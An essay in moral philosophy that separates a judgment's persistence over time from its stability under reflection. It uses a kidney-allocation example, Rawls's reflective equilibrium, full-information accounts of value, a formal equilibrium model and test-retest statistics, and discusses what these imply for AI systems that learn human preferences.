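# Persistence over Time and Stability under Reflection as Tests of Idealized Preferences

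## Two senses in which a judgment can be stable

People usually call a judgment stable when it lasts, as when someone who opposed the death penalty ten years ago still opposes it today. Philosophers often mean instead that the person would still hold the judgment after learning more and thinking harder. The two properties often occur together, and many authors use one word for both, but a judgment can have either without the other. The difference matters in moral philosophy, where several influential accounts give special authority to judgments that would survive reflection. It also matters in artificial intelligence, where engineers build systems that infer what people want from the answers they happen to give.

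Suppose two patients need a kidney and the hospital has only one. One has waited six years for a transplant and would gain about five years of life from it. The other has waited one year and would gain fifteen. Who should get the kidney?

Four people answer this question every Monday for some months.

Ana always chooses the patient who has waited longer. She has thought about the ten extra years the other patient would gain, and she would give the same answer after better arguments than those she has heard so far.

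Ben always chooses the patient who has waited longer, too. He made up his mind on the first Monday, because taking turns seemed fair, and he has not thought about it since. If he considered what ten more years of life are worth to the person who lives them, he would switch.

Chloe fills in the form while doing something else. Some weeks she ticks one patient and some weeks the other. But whenever she thinks the question through, she favours the patient who has waited longer, and further argument does not change her mind.

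Dev's answers also vary, and more thought would never settle them. He favours the patient who has waited longer after hearing a case for fairness, and the other patient after hearing a case for saving the most years of life.

| | The judgment would survive reflection | The judgment would not survive reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer every week** | Ana: has thought about it and would keep her view | Ben: has never gone back to it |
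| **Answer varies from week to week** | Chloe: careless on the form, settled when she thinks | Dev: goes with the last argument he heard |

### One course of events and many possible ones

The rows of the table concern persistence. A judgment persists from *t*₁ to *t*₂ if the person gives the same answer to the same question at both times, or *a*(*t*₁) = *a*(*t*₂), where *a*(*t*) is the answer at time *t*. Anyone with two dated answers can check this. With more than two, one can measure the degree of persistence by counting how often the person gave their usual answer. Persistence is always relative to an interval, since a view that lasts a week may not last a decade.

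Some views do last that long. Erber, Hodges and Wilson cite a study of civil rights workers whose political attitudes changed little over 20 years. Giving the same answer for 20 years does not establish that these people were all like Ana, even though activists presumably think about politics a good deal. Erber and colleagues also quote the psychologist Gordon Allport, who remarked in 1935 that attitudes often persist through life in the form they took in childhood or youth, which sounds much more like Ben.

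The columns concern stability under reflection. A judgment is stable in this sense if the person would keep it after weighing further information, arguments and alternatives. Let *I* be the set of such inputs, and let *r(i)* be the judgment the person would make after weighing *i*. A judgment *a* is stable under reflection, relative to *I*, if *r(i)* = *a* for every *i* in *I*.

Ana will never encounter most of these inputs. Ten considerations about kidneys could reach her in 3,628,800 different orders, and she will experience at most one of them, probably with several considerations missing. Her judgment is stable under reflection only if she would have reached it in the other orders too. Stability under reflection therefore depends on a whole range of possible courses of events, while persistence depends only on the actual one.

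An example with two coins makes the contrast more exact. *Credal resilience* describes a person who has plenty of evidence that coin A is fair and no evidence either way about coin B. The person's credence (degree of belief) that the next toss will land heads is 0.5 for both. Four heads in a row then barely change the credence about coin A but raise the credence about coin B. Laplace's rule of succession can quantify the difference. Under this rule, someone who initially treats every bias as equally likely and then sees *h* heads in *n* tosses should expect heads next with probability (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Four heads therefore raise the probability for coin B from 0.5 to about 0.83, but if coin A has already landed heads in half of 2,000 tosses, they raise its probability only from 0.5 to about 0.501.

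Now suppose that nobody tosses either coin again. Both credences stay at 0.5 for good. They persist equally well, and they still differ in how they would have responded to evidence. (Reflection on a moral question takes in arguments as well as evidence, so the coins are a simplification.)

The set *I* should include only honest inputs that bear on the case as described. If Ana hears that the patient who has waited longer has died, she will change her answer, but she is then answering a new question. If a convincing lie would overturn her judgment, that shouldn't count against it either. Even with these limits, it may be too much to ask that no input would change her judgment. A claim of stability under reflection is usually best read as covering a wide range of inputs, which the person making the claim ought to specify.

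The method of reflective equilibrium sets the most demanding standard for how widely a person must reflect. It aims at a state where a person's judgments and principles agree after the person has revised each in light of the other. In its ideal form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, the person considers every plausible principle and all the relevant arguments, and John Rawls, the political philosopher who made the method famous, doubted that anyone could reach that ideal.

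### Why neither property implies the other

Ben's judgment persists by inertia, because he has not reconsidered it. Inertia does not make a judgment wrong, since someone just as incurious might have hit on an answer that would survive every argument. But when a judgment lasts for this reason, its persistence gives us very little evidence about whether it would survive reflection.

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, studied people in something like Ben's position. He chose four health beliefs that college students accepted as truisms, including that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal and that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. Average agreement on a 15-point scale was 12.44 among students who read nothing for or against a belief, and 9.94 among students who read a single attack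 of about 600 words containing two counterarguments. McGuire explained the difference by arguing that people avoid arguments against such beliefs, so they remain very confident but have no practice defending them. Fransen (2023) likewise describes widely shared and unquestioned beliefs as particularly vulnerable to attack.

This is good evidence that confidence is a poor guide to how a belief will fare under attack, but weaker evidence about reflection. The messages were propaganda, as McGuire told the students afterwards, and the students had five minutes for each passage. With more time and a chance to check the claims, some of them might have returned to their original view. The mean of 9.94 is also above the midpoint of the scale, so on average the students' belief weakened but they did not reject it.

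Chloe's case shows that the implication also fails in the other direction. Her view about the two patients stays the same, but the answers she ticks change because of response noise, meaning variation that comes from things like inattention or mood rather than a change of mind.

Whether one can say even this much about Chloe depends on what a preference is. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) treat preferences as mental states that guide choice. Many economists have instead used the word as shorthand for patterns of behaviour. On one version of that view, revealed preference theory, a person strictly prefers one option to another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. By that standard, Chloe has no strict preference between the patients, and nothing distinguishes her from Dev. On the mental-state view, she has a preference but reports it badly. A reader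 who doubts that Chloe holds a view between Mondays can restate the case as one in which she reaches the same conclusion every time she thinks carefully.

Besides noise, a fundamental change in preference can keep a judgment that is stable under reflection from persisting. Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish preferences that change because a person learns something from preferences that change fundamentally, where no new information explains the shift. Ana's preference might change fundamentally. At forty, she would keep her answer in the face of any argument, but by seventy she may care more about years of life without any argument having persuaded her. Her judgment at forty would then have been stable under reflection without persisting, so a claim that a judgment is stable under reflection must also specify when the person holds it.

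Decision theorists often assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A man who thought the two patients' claims exactly equal, and would go on thinking so whatever he heard, might tick boxes at random and leave the same untidy record as Dev. But his judgment that the claims are equal would survive reflection, even though the form has no box for it. Dev has a definite opinion each Monday, but it depends on what he heard last, so he has no settled view.

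### Neighbouring ideas, and a warning about the word "stability"

Stability under reflection is easy to confuse with simply not changing one's mind. Suppose a friend sends Ben the arguments for the other patient, and Ben skims the message without considering it. His answer stays the same through entrenchment, which means that contrary considerations reached him but he did not take them in or weigh them. The definition excludes this case because it concerns what a person would say after weighing the input.

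But not everyone who keeps the same judgment is entrenched. Ana may understand an argument and conclude that it is weak or that she had already allowed for it. Donskov, in a 2026 thesis on the resilience of beliefs, gives an account of when it is rational to resist counterevidence, and people who resist on good grounds are like Ana. An observer, though, may hear the same reply, "Still her," from both Ana and Ben.

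A considered judgment is one that a person makes while informed, calm and without a personal stake, since these conditions favour getting it right. Whether a judgment is considered depends on how the person made it, whereas its stability under reflection depends on whether more thought would change it. Ben might have been perfectly calm and disinterested on that first Monday, and known all the medical facts, and still have missed the argument that would change his mind. Neither property guarantees truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that someone can meet all the conditions for a considered judgment, be confident in it, and be badly mistaken.

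An idealized preference is what a person would prefer under improved conditions, such as full information and careful thought. Ana's matches the answer she already gives, and Chloe's matches the answer she gives on her attentive days. Ben's is the opposite of every answer he has ticked, assuming he would stay with the other patient once he had switched, and Dev may not have an idealized preference.

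The literature uses the word "stability" for several of these things. *Moral Change or Noise* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) uses "response stability" for how consistently a person picks the same patient when the same kidney case comes up again, which is persistence. Social psychologists sometimes use the word more broadly. In *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength*, Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) describe powerful attitudes as "stable across time and in the face of counter-attitudinal information", which covers both lasting and withstanding opposition. Elsewhere they list persistence over time and resistance to change as separate qualities. Resistance to change is not the same as stability under reflection, because an attitude counts as resistant whether the person holding it has answered the objections or ignored them.

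These qualities deserve separate names even if they usually occur together. Eaton and colleagues think the same about features of strong attitudes, such as how important an attitude is to a person and how certain the person is of it. They would name two features separately if the features have different causes or different effects, however strongly they correlate. In one set of studies they review, importance and certainty both predicted whether people intended to vote, but only importance predicted whether they voted. Similarly, even if most people whose answers persist were like Ana, Ben's answers would persist for a different reason, and a good argument would affect him differently.

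### Why the difference matters to a value learner

A value learner is a system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or statements. Its data are dated answers, often all from one date, but it is frequently meant to learn something those answers don't record. Keswani and colleagues, for instance, discuss aligning AI to the "ideal" preference that a user thinks suitable, and argue that AI should follow legitimate changes of moral view while disregarding changes that come from fatigue or inattention. Such a target depends on what people would conclude after reflection.

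Ana and Ben produce identical lists, so no statistical method can distinguish between them using only their answers to this question.

Chloe and Dev can be just as hard to tell apart. Suppose Chloe thinks the question through on 40% of Mondays, always picking the patient who has waited longer when she does, and ticks a box at random on the rest. She then picks that patient with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Suppose Dev always goes with the last argument he heard, and on 70% of Mondays that is the argument for waiting time. He also picks the patient who has waited longer with probability 0.7. If the weeks are independent, their records differ only by chance, so observing more Mondays will not distinguish them.

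Asking more often helps in Chloe's case. If a value learner takes the majority of her answers over 25 Mondays, it will recover her considered view about 98% of the time. Dev's majority answer will most likely favour waiting time too, but that result depends on which arguments happened to reach him. Ben's majority answer will always be the one he would reject on reflection. A learner that treats consistency as a sign of quality would do worse, since it would give Ben's answers as much weight as Ana's and more than Chloe's.

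Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even when collected over several sessions, do not show why people changed their preferences, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons. That should help with Chloe and Dev, whose inconsistent answers give a designer cause to ask. But Ben's answers are consistent, so a designer who follows up only on inconsistencies will never ask him for his reasons.

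## What reflective equilibrium and idealized-preference accounts ask for

Rawls initially asked for both persistence over time and stability under reflection. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), published twenty years before the book that made reflective equilibrium famous, he tried to describe a reasonable way of deciding between people whose interests conflict. He compared this task to the study of inductive logic, where one collects seemingly trustworthy judgments about evidence, looks for principles that would yield them, and then tests those principles. The results therefore depend heavily on which moral judgments one starts with.

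### Rawls's conditions in 1951

Rawls takes his starting judgments only from people he calls competent judges. A competent judge is of at least normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, and can imagine what the conflicting interests mean to the people who have them. He is also reasonable, which means, among other things, that he is always willing to reconsider an opinion when given further evidence or reasons.

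A competent judge can still judge badly, so Rawls adds seven conditions on the judgment itself. The judge must be safe from the consequences of his verdict (i) and have nothing to gain from it (ii). The case must be an actual conflict of interests, preferably of an ordinary kind (iii). The judge must have inquired carefully into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair chance to state their side (iv). He must feel certain of the judgment (v), and it must be stable (vi). He must not have reached it by consciously applying an ethical principle (vii), since Rawls wants to use these judgments to test principles and the test would otherwise be circular.

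Rawls calls a judgment "stable" if competent judges have given the same judgment on similar cases at other times and in other places. None of their judgments on that kind of case counts if they decide one way one day and another way the next, or if a third of them decide one way, a third the other way, and the rest say they don't know. Condition (vi) therefore requires persistence in the judgments of a group, so one judge who repeats himself for ten years does not satisfy it if his colleagues disagree with him. Rawls imposes the condition because he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that a judgment is correct when competent people disagree about it.

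Ben's weekly form describes an imaginary case, which condition (iii) rules out, so suppose he sits on a real hospital committee instead. If his colleagues also favour the patient who has waited longer, he meets condition (vi) however little he has thought about the question. Condition (iv) is harder to meet, but not very hard. Ben would meet it if he read the medical files and listened to both patients on the first Monday, even if he never thought about the question again.

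Agreement is of limited help here. McGuire's students shared health beliefs they had no practice defending, and a group like that easily satisfies condition (vi). Rawls's remaining protection is the judge's willingness to reconsider, but if nobody challenges the judge, that willingness doesn't show whether his judgments would survive a challenge.

Rawls introduces the challenges later in the procedure and directs them at principles. He gives four grounds for accepting a principle. It should reproduce the considered judgments of many judges over a wide range of cases. It should be able to win their agreement after open criticism. It should help with cases that had left people perplexed. Finally, when it conflicts with a considered judgment, people who see the conflict should sometimes conclude that the judgment was mistaken. In Rawls's example, competent people often blame others for character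 traits that those others would have had even if they had chosen otherwise. The people doing the blaming frequently withdraw it when someone points out that it breaks a rule they accept.

In the 1951 account, a judgment must persist over time to be considered. It could meet all seven conditions, including agreement across judges and years, and still be rejected on reflection because it conflicts with a principle.

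### What changed in 1971 and 1974

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls kept the idea of considered judgments but relaxed the conditions for making them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the person should have the ability, opportunity and desire to reach the right decision, and should set aside judgments made with hesitation or little confidence. The class of competent judges no longer appears. Rawls writes that for the purposes of the book only the views of the reader and the author count (quoted in Knight, *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*).

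What became of persistence is less clear. The encyclopedia's version of the conditions omits it. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, report that a person must have some confidence in the judgment or be able to keep it constant over a certain period. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a philosophy course handout, lists instability over time as a separate ground for exclusion. On either of the last two readings, condition (vi) becomes a requirement on one person's record, without the agreement of others that justified it in 1951, and Ben would easily meet it.

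Rawls could set weaker conditions on the inputs because he now required much more of the process. To reach a narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that fit her existing judgments and corrects minor irregularities. Someone who has always favoured the patient who has waited longer might adopt a principle about taking turns, notice one or two judgments that don't fit, and revise them. To reach a wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles and the philosophical arguments for them, and she may find that the principle about turns was wrong from the beginning. Rawls thought only the wide kind justifies anything, and he called even our firmest convictions provisional fixed points.

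Rawls's "The Independence of Moral Theory" (1974), which the handout quotes, takes this process to its limit by seeking the moral conception, or conceptions, that would survive "rational consideration of all feasible conceptions and all reasonable arguments for them."

This is very close to stability under reflection as defined above, with "all reasonable arguments" as the set *I*. But a whole moral conception has to survive those arguments, so a single judgment passes only as part of one. Rawls also doesn't require any particular length of time, so someone who could weigh every reasonable argument in an afternoon would have done all he asks. In practice he settled for comparing his theory with a few familiar rivals, which he said moves us closer to the ideal without reaching it.

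Norman Daniels, the philosopher who did most to develop the wide version, wanted principles to answer to background theories as well, such as theories of what a person is or what role morality plays in society. He required that these theories rest to some degree on judgments other than the ones they are supposed to support. Suppose someone supports her verdict about the kidney with a theory of fairness, but believes the theory only because it gives the verdict she thinks is right. Her judgment and her theory agree perfectly, but the agreement gives the judgment no support, because the theory is not an independent test of it.

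A person who reaches equilibrium may not stay there. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the equilibrium is not guaranteed to be stable, because new elements may arise in our thinking and lead us to modify it. The entry describes equilibrium as the point where we are no longer inclined to revise. Ben isn't inclined to revise either, so equilibrium must also require that the lack of inclination result from reflection.

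### Filtering judgments before reflection begins

If reflection tests our judgments, there may be no need to discard any beforehand. Several philosophers think none should be discarded at that stage, and most of their arguments concern the filter for confidence.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Raz objected that having little confidence in a judgment is no reason to dismiss it before we start, even if we will probably end up rejecting it.

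Knight's example shows how much filtering out low-confidence judgments can distort the choice between principles. Principles *P* and *Q* each imply a verdict on the same ten cases. I accept all ten of *P*'s verdicts, but with little confidence. I accept one of *Q*'s verdicts with complete confidence and have no confidence in the other nine. The filter leaves only the one firm judgment, which *Q* fits, so *Q* wins even though *P* does better in nine of the ten cases. Knight claims that I ought to weigh the firm judgment against the rest, which the filter prevents. He allows that it might matter enough to outweigh them.

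Rechnitzer and Schmidt go further and reject all preselection of moral judgments. A filter for calmness may remove anger that alerts people to an injustice they can't yet describe. A filter for impartiality, at least if applied strictly, may remove what members of a badly treated group know from their own experience. They borrow an example from Sem de Maagt to argue against a filter for confidence. When most people thought homosexuality was a sin, someone who judged otherwise may well have been hesitant, but a method of moral inquiry should not discard the judgment for that reason.

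They grant that filters have some use. Fear and self-interest often cause errors, and an inquirer short of time has fewer judgments to check if she drops the suspicious ones. They propose that she instead treat these suspicions as reasons for doubting a judgment during reflection, so that she can still weigh them against whatever supports it. The course handout makes much the same suggestion.

Most of this also counts against a filter for persistence, and in one respect it counts more strongly. We can adapt Knight's example by replacing confidence with consistency. A woman answers ten questions on 25 occasions. On nine of them she gives *P*'s answer about 70% of the time, and on the tenth she always gives *Q*'s. A filter that demands 90% consistency deletes the nine questions, and the one that remains fits *Q* perfectly. But if she had been tossing a coin on those nine questions, the chance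 of her majority answers all agreeing with *P* would have been only about 1 in 512, so the filter has discarded good evidence about what she thinks.

A persistence requirement would also count against De Maagt's doubter. Someone who is starting to question what everybody around him believes may well give different answers in different weeks, while his neighbours, who haven't begun to question it, repeat themselves. In this respect persistence seems to me a worse entry requirement than confidence, because reflection changes people's answers, and a person halfway through the process Rawls recommends will have a less consistent record than one who has never started.

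T. M. Scanlon's objection, which *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* applies to both hesitant and unstable judgments, is that ideally we would want principles that explain these judgments too. That seems right unless an answer varies purely because of response noise, in which case a moral principle has nothing to explain. But one has to find out whether the variation is noise, and deleting the answer is a poor way to do so.

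Some critics have the opposite worry, that reflective equilibrium justifies too much. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine a person whose considered judgment is that one is morally required to occasionally kill at random. He is calm, confident and informed, and he adjusts all his other beliefs to fit. The question is whether the method has justified his view. Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that a wide equilibrium does not allow him to hold on to a judgment no matter what. He has to answer the case against it, including arguments from human rights and versions of the Golden Rule, and it is hard to think of any credible premise on his side. They concede that they can't prove he would give up the judgment. Their reply also relies on his actually weighing those arguments, because if he only hears them out, his judgment survives through entrenchment.

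### Accounts based on better-informed preferences

Related accounts, which philosophers usually call full-information accounts, are based on what a person would want if he knew more, rather than on moving back and forth between judgments and principles. They differ a good deal over how to interpret "would".

Richard Brandt came to his version partly through dissatisfaction with reflective equilibrium. He complained, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that nobody had given a reason to think that how strongly a person initially believes something corresponds to how credible it is. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) he proposed to test desires with facts. The person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times, and a desire is rational if it survives this treatment. Brandt called the treatment cognitive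 psychotherapy. The information has to work by itself, without help from anyone's authority or value judgments. (Early conditioning may also put a desire beyond the reach of facts, and then it survives for a less impressive reason.)

Peter Railton's account in "Moral Realism" (1986) involves two versions of the same person, one actual and one fully informed. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make things worse. The fully informed version, whom Railton calls Lonnie-Plus, would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. Lonnie-Plus isn't thirsty and may have no use for clear liquids himself, but the account depends on what he would want for someone in Lonnie's position. An idealized preference can therefore differ from anything the idealized person would choose for his own life.

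In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis asked for imagination more than for facts. He held that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Someone who wants to care more about music already values it in this sense, but whether music is a value depends on whether people like us would be disposed to value it after imagining a life with it as fully as possible.

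David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) contains the test closest to ordinary observation. Gauthier counts preferences as considered if what a person chooses agrees with what he says he prefers, and if the preferences are stable under experience and reflection. Chloe fails the first part on her careless Mondays, when she ticks a patient she wouldn't defend, and Dev fails the second. Whether Ben passes depends on how one reads "stable", because his preference has survived all his experience so far but would not survive an argument he hasn't met. Gauthier's condition is a test of reflection only if "stable" covers arguments the person hasn't met yet.

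Eliezer Yudkowsky had a different purpose in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where he asked what a very powerful artificial intelligence should be built to do. He proposed that it act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, rather than on their current wishes, which might be ignorant or confused. It should act only where the results of this extrapolation cohere. He used the word "spread" for cases where the extrapolation could come out in many different ways, and Dev's view of the two patients has a lot of it.

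| Account | What varies | What stays fixed | Part played by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls, wide reflective equilibrium | The principles and arguments a person considers | No judgment is permanently fixed | None in the ideal |
| Brandt | How often and how vividly a person attends to the facts | The desires he starts with; no value judgments among the inputs | Repetition takes time |
| Railton | The adviser's knowledge, reasoning and imagination | The actual person's constitution and circumstances | None |
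| Lewis | Imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question | The dispositions of people like us | None |
| Gauthier | What a person lives through and thinks about | Agreement between his choices and his statements | Experience takes time |
| Yudkowsky | Knowledge, speed of thought, character and shared upbringing | The present people with whom the extrapolation starts | The extrapolation covers imagined years |

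On all six accounts, the time between two identical answers matters only for what happens during it. Brandt's patient repeatedly goes over the facts, and Gauthier's agent has experiences that might have changed his mind. Neither happens during Ben's months of Mondays.

### A model of reaching equilibrium

All these accounts suppose that reflection leads to a particular outcome, though Rawls acknowledged that a person may have no unique equilibrium. He also acknowledged that both her initial judgments and the course of her reflection could affect where she ends up.

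Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model of how a person reaches reflective equilibrium. The model has a fixed pool of sentences about some topic, including the negation of each, and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts, which may contradict each other in ways she hasn't noticed. Her *theory* is a consistent set of sentences from the same pool that serve as principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

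Three things make a position better. The theory should *account* for the commitments, which means that it should imply them and little else. It should be *systematic*, in that a few principles imply a lot. And the commitments should be *faithful* to the ones she began with, so that she hasn't simply changed the subject. Beisbart and colleagues give each of these a score between 0 and 1 and add up the weighted scores:

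*Z* = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Each score has the form 1 − *x*², where *x* measures the shortfall. For faithfulness, *x* is the number of initial commitments she has dropped or denied, divided by the number of sentences (counting a sentence and its negation as one). Because *x* is squared, the first few departures barely lower the score, and each further one lowers it more than the last.

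The person then alternates between two steps. She holds her commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest *Z*, then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest *Z*. If several options tie, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise chooses at random. She stops when she reaches a fixed point, where neither step changes anything. She always reaches one because *Z* never falls and there are finitely many positions.

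The main example has seven sentences. Sentence *s*₁ implies *s*₃, *s*₄, *s*₅ and the negation of *s*₆. Sentence *s*₂ implies *s*₅, *s*₆, *s*₇ and the negation of *s*₄. So *s*₁ and *s*₂ can't both be true. In the most instructive of the four cases Beisbart and colleagues discuss, the person begins by accepting *s*₃ through *s*₇ and has no opinion about *s*₁ or *s*₂. These two can be thought of as rival principles that each explain about half of what she believes. The published formulas give the following scores.

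| Step | What the person does | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts *s*₂ and *s*₃ as her theory | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| 2 | Accepts all that the theory implies, and so denies *s*₄ | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3 | Drops *s*₃ from the theory, leaving only *s*₂ | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4 | Drops *s*₃ from her commitments | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

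After step 4 nothing changes. She has one principle, and it implies exactly what she believes. This is also a *global optimum*, meaning no other combination of theory and commitments would score higher, given where she began.

But it is not the only one. At step 1 the theory made up of *s*₁ and *s*₇ would have scored just as well, and the model chose between the two at random. If it had chosen the other theory, she would have ended with *s*₁ as her principle, kept *s*₄, which she now denies, and denied *s*₆, which she now accepts. Only one of her five original commitments, *s*₅, survives on both routes. Questioning her afterwards, however often, would not reveal this, because on either route she has finished revising and will keep giving the same answers.

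The last step is also close, since dropping *s*₃ raises *Z* by only about 0.001. She would have kept it if faithfulness had a weight of 0.12 and systematicity 0.53. Beisbart and colleagues point out that whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative, as an old complaint has it, depends on how much weight one gives to the initial commitments, so the complaint can't have a general answer. In separate work, Baumberger and Brun describe the finished position as stable between a "conservative" pull from what a person started with and a "progressive" pull from her epistemic goals.

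A fixed point need not be a global optimum. The person never changes her theory and her commitments in the same step, so she can get stuck in a position that she could improve only by changing both together. Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 simulations with random starting commitments, and 95% ended at a global optimum. In another 500, where they varied the weights instead, 88% did. About 71% of the first group and 57% of the second met a stricter standard, which requires the theory to imply all of the commitments and nothing else.

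These numbers are encouraging for such a simple procedure, but they come from one small network of seven sentences, and I wouldn't expect the percentages to carry over to anyone's actual moral views. The remaining runs are more interesting here because they show that a position can persist perfectly after real reflection and still fall short of what the reflection was for. In 5% of the first group of runs, someone reflected properly by the rules of the model and settled on a position they would have kept indefinitely, even though a better one was available.

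The model also covers only narrow equilibrium. The proof that the process ends works because all the sentences and arguments are fixed from the start. In wide equilibrium, someone may introduce a new principle later, and the proof doesn't show that a person who keeps receiving new arguments will ever stop revising.

In "Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?" (2023), Andreas Freivogel used simulations with a model of reflective equilibrium to study whether the process leads people to agree. It brought differing views closer together but didn't produce a unique result. He concluded that reflective equilibrium supports a form of pluralism without implying that every view is acceptable.

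### Starting points, order, and what to do about them

The route can matter in more ways in real life than in a network of seven sentences. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. The exercises were short, and years of thought might reduce these effects, but the result counts against the hope that expert reflection alone will remove them.

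It gets harder if reflection includes more than arguments, as Knight, following Michael DePaul, thinks it should. A white middle-class man might see a moral question differently after watching a film about the daily lives of black working-class women. Knight regards this as a legitimate correction to the man's limited upbringing, and he asks people to seek out experiences that offset their biases. That seems sensible, but it greatly enlarges the set *I*, and two people who follow the advice conscientiously will have different experiences.

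Full-information accounts need even more experience, and two philosophers doubted that one person could have it all. David Sobel, in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), considered someone who tries to compare the lives open to her by experiencing each of them. If she lives through them one after another, what she learns from the first will affect how she experiences the second. Some lives depend on ignorance of the others, so she can't get to know them properly once she knows the alternatives. She could forget each life before beginning the next, but she would still have to compare them later from some standpoint, and it is unclear which standpoint would be fair to all of them. Connie Rosati, in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), added that absorbing all this would change a person a great deal. My fully informed self may no longer care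 about what I care about, so it is not obvious why I should defer to her.

Railton's account provides a partial reply, because Lonnie-Plus is supposed to advise Lonnie as he is, not turn him into Lonnie-Plus. This deals with preferences that make sense only for the idealized person. It helps less with Rosati's question, since what Lonnie-Plus wants for Lonnie still depends on what sort of person all that information has made Lonnie-Plus.

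Joe Carlsmith's essay "On the limits of idealized values" (2021) considers the difficulty for a person who wants guidance. There are many ways to idealize him, and they may lead to conflicting results. He could ask an idealized version of himself which has authority, but he would first have to choose a way of idealizing. Carlsmith thinks that at some point a person may have to decide what to care about, with no further fact about his idealized self to settle it.

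Defenders of reflective equilibrium are less troubled when two routes of reflection lead to different positions. According to the encyclopedia, Scanlon advises going back to where the routes parted and asking whether each choice made there was a good one. Often one wasn't, and the person can then revise. If both choices seem equally good, Scanlon accepts that the two positions are equally justified, and he doesn't consider this relativism. The encyclopedia also notes that a theory of order effects is one of the things to consider during reflection, so a person who knows about these effects can try to compensate.

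A more cautious option is to apply the strict definition to a single judgment and call it stable under reflection only if it comes out the same on every acceptable route. Yudkowsky's restriction to wishes that cohere applies a similar idea across people instead of routes.

The drawback of this rule is that fewer judgments qualify, perhaps far fewer. In the seven-sentence example, only one of the person's five initial commitments qualifies. Somebody also has to decide which routes are acceptable, and people who disagree about the two patients may well disagree about that too.

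## What asking the same question again measures

Researchers can ask a person the same question twice, which psychologists call test-retest measurement, but they cannot compare the conclusions she would reach through every acceptable way of reflecting. Repeating the question measures persistence directly. Whether it measures anything else depends on why some answers change. The person may have changed her mind, or one of her two answers may have been response noise.

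### Two dates

Suppose a question with two possible answers is asked twice, and everybody has a fixed view. Each time, each person ticks the wrong box with probability *e*, independently of what she did before. Her two answers differ if she makes exactly one error, which happens with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If 14% of answers change, an error rate of about 7.6%, or one answer in thirteen, is enough to produce all of the changes without anybody changing her mind.

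The same 14% would appear if nobody made errors and 14% of people changed their minds, or if people erred 5% of the time and 5.6% changed their minds. Asking on two dates gives one observed number for two unknowns, so a larger sample doesn't help distinguish errors from changes of mind.

Asking the same question on two dates can reveal a change that runs mostly in one direction. If the error rate is the same on both dates, errors cause about as many switches in one direction as in the other, whatever the balance of opinion. So if 10% of a group switch towards the patient who would gain more years and only 4% switch away, a constant error rate doesn't explain the difference. The cause might still be temporary, such as a news story that people forget within a month.

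### A third date

Consider again someone with a fixed view who switches answers between the first date and the second. One of her two answers was an error, and it is equally likely to have been either. If the first was the error, her new answer is her real view, and she will repeat it at the third date with probability 1 − *e*. If the second was the error, she will repeat it only if she errs again, which has probability *e*. The chance that she keeps the new answer is therefore ½(1 − *e*) + ½*e*, which is one half whatever the value of *e*. This remains true if some people err much more often than others, because it is true of each of them.

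Someone whose mind has changed for good will keep the new answer at the third date unless she makes an error then. Suppose we ignore that error, a share *L* of the switches were lasting, and half of the other switchers keep the new answer. The share of all switchers who keep it is then *k* = *L* + ½(1 − *L*), so *L* = 2*k* − 1. If 65% keep it, about 30% of the switches were lasting. Allowing for a 5% error rate at the third date raises this estimate to about a third.

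The calculation assumes that people err equally often at every date, that their errors are independent, and that nobody changes her mind again before the third date. It also assumes that people don't repeat an answer just because they remember giving it. The table shows what happens when some of these assumptions fail.

| What actually happens | Switch between dates 1 and 2 | Switchers who keep the new answer at date 3 |
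|---|---|---|
| Errors only, at 7.6% on every date | 14% | 50% |
| Errors only, at 10% on date 1 and 5% afterwards | 14% | 66% |
| Errors at 5% on every date, and 5.6% change their minds for good between dates 1 and 2 | 14% | 66% |
| No errors, but a fifth of judgments have an even chance of changing in each interval and the rest a 5% chance | 14% | 63% |
| No errors, and 14% change their minds for good between dates 1 and 2 | 14% | 100% |

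In three of these cases, about 65% of switchers keep the new answer, including one case where nobody has changed her mind and one where every switch is a real change of mind. The two rows that give 66% can't be distinguished, even in principle, without other evidence. A person's first answer can differ from her later view because her view has changed or because she was still getting used to the form, and both produce the same pattern over three dates.

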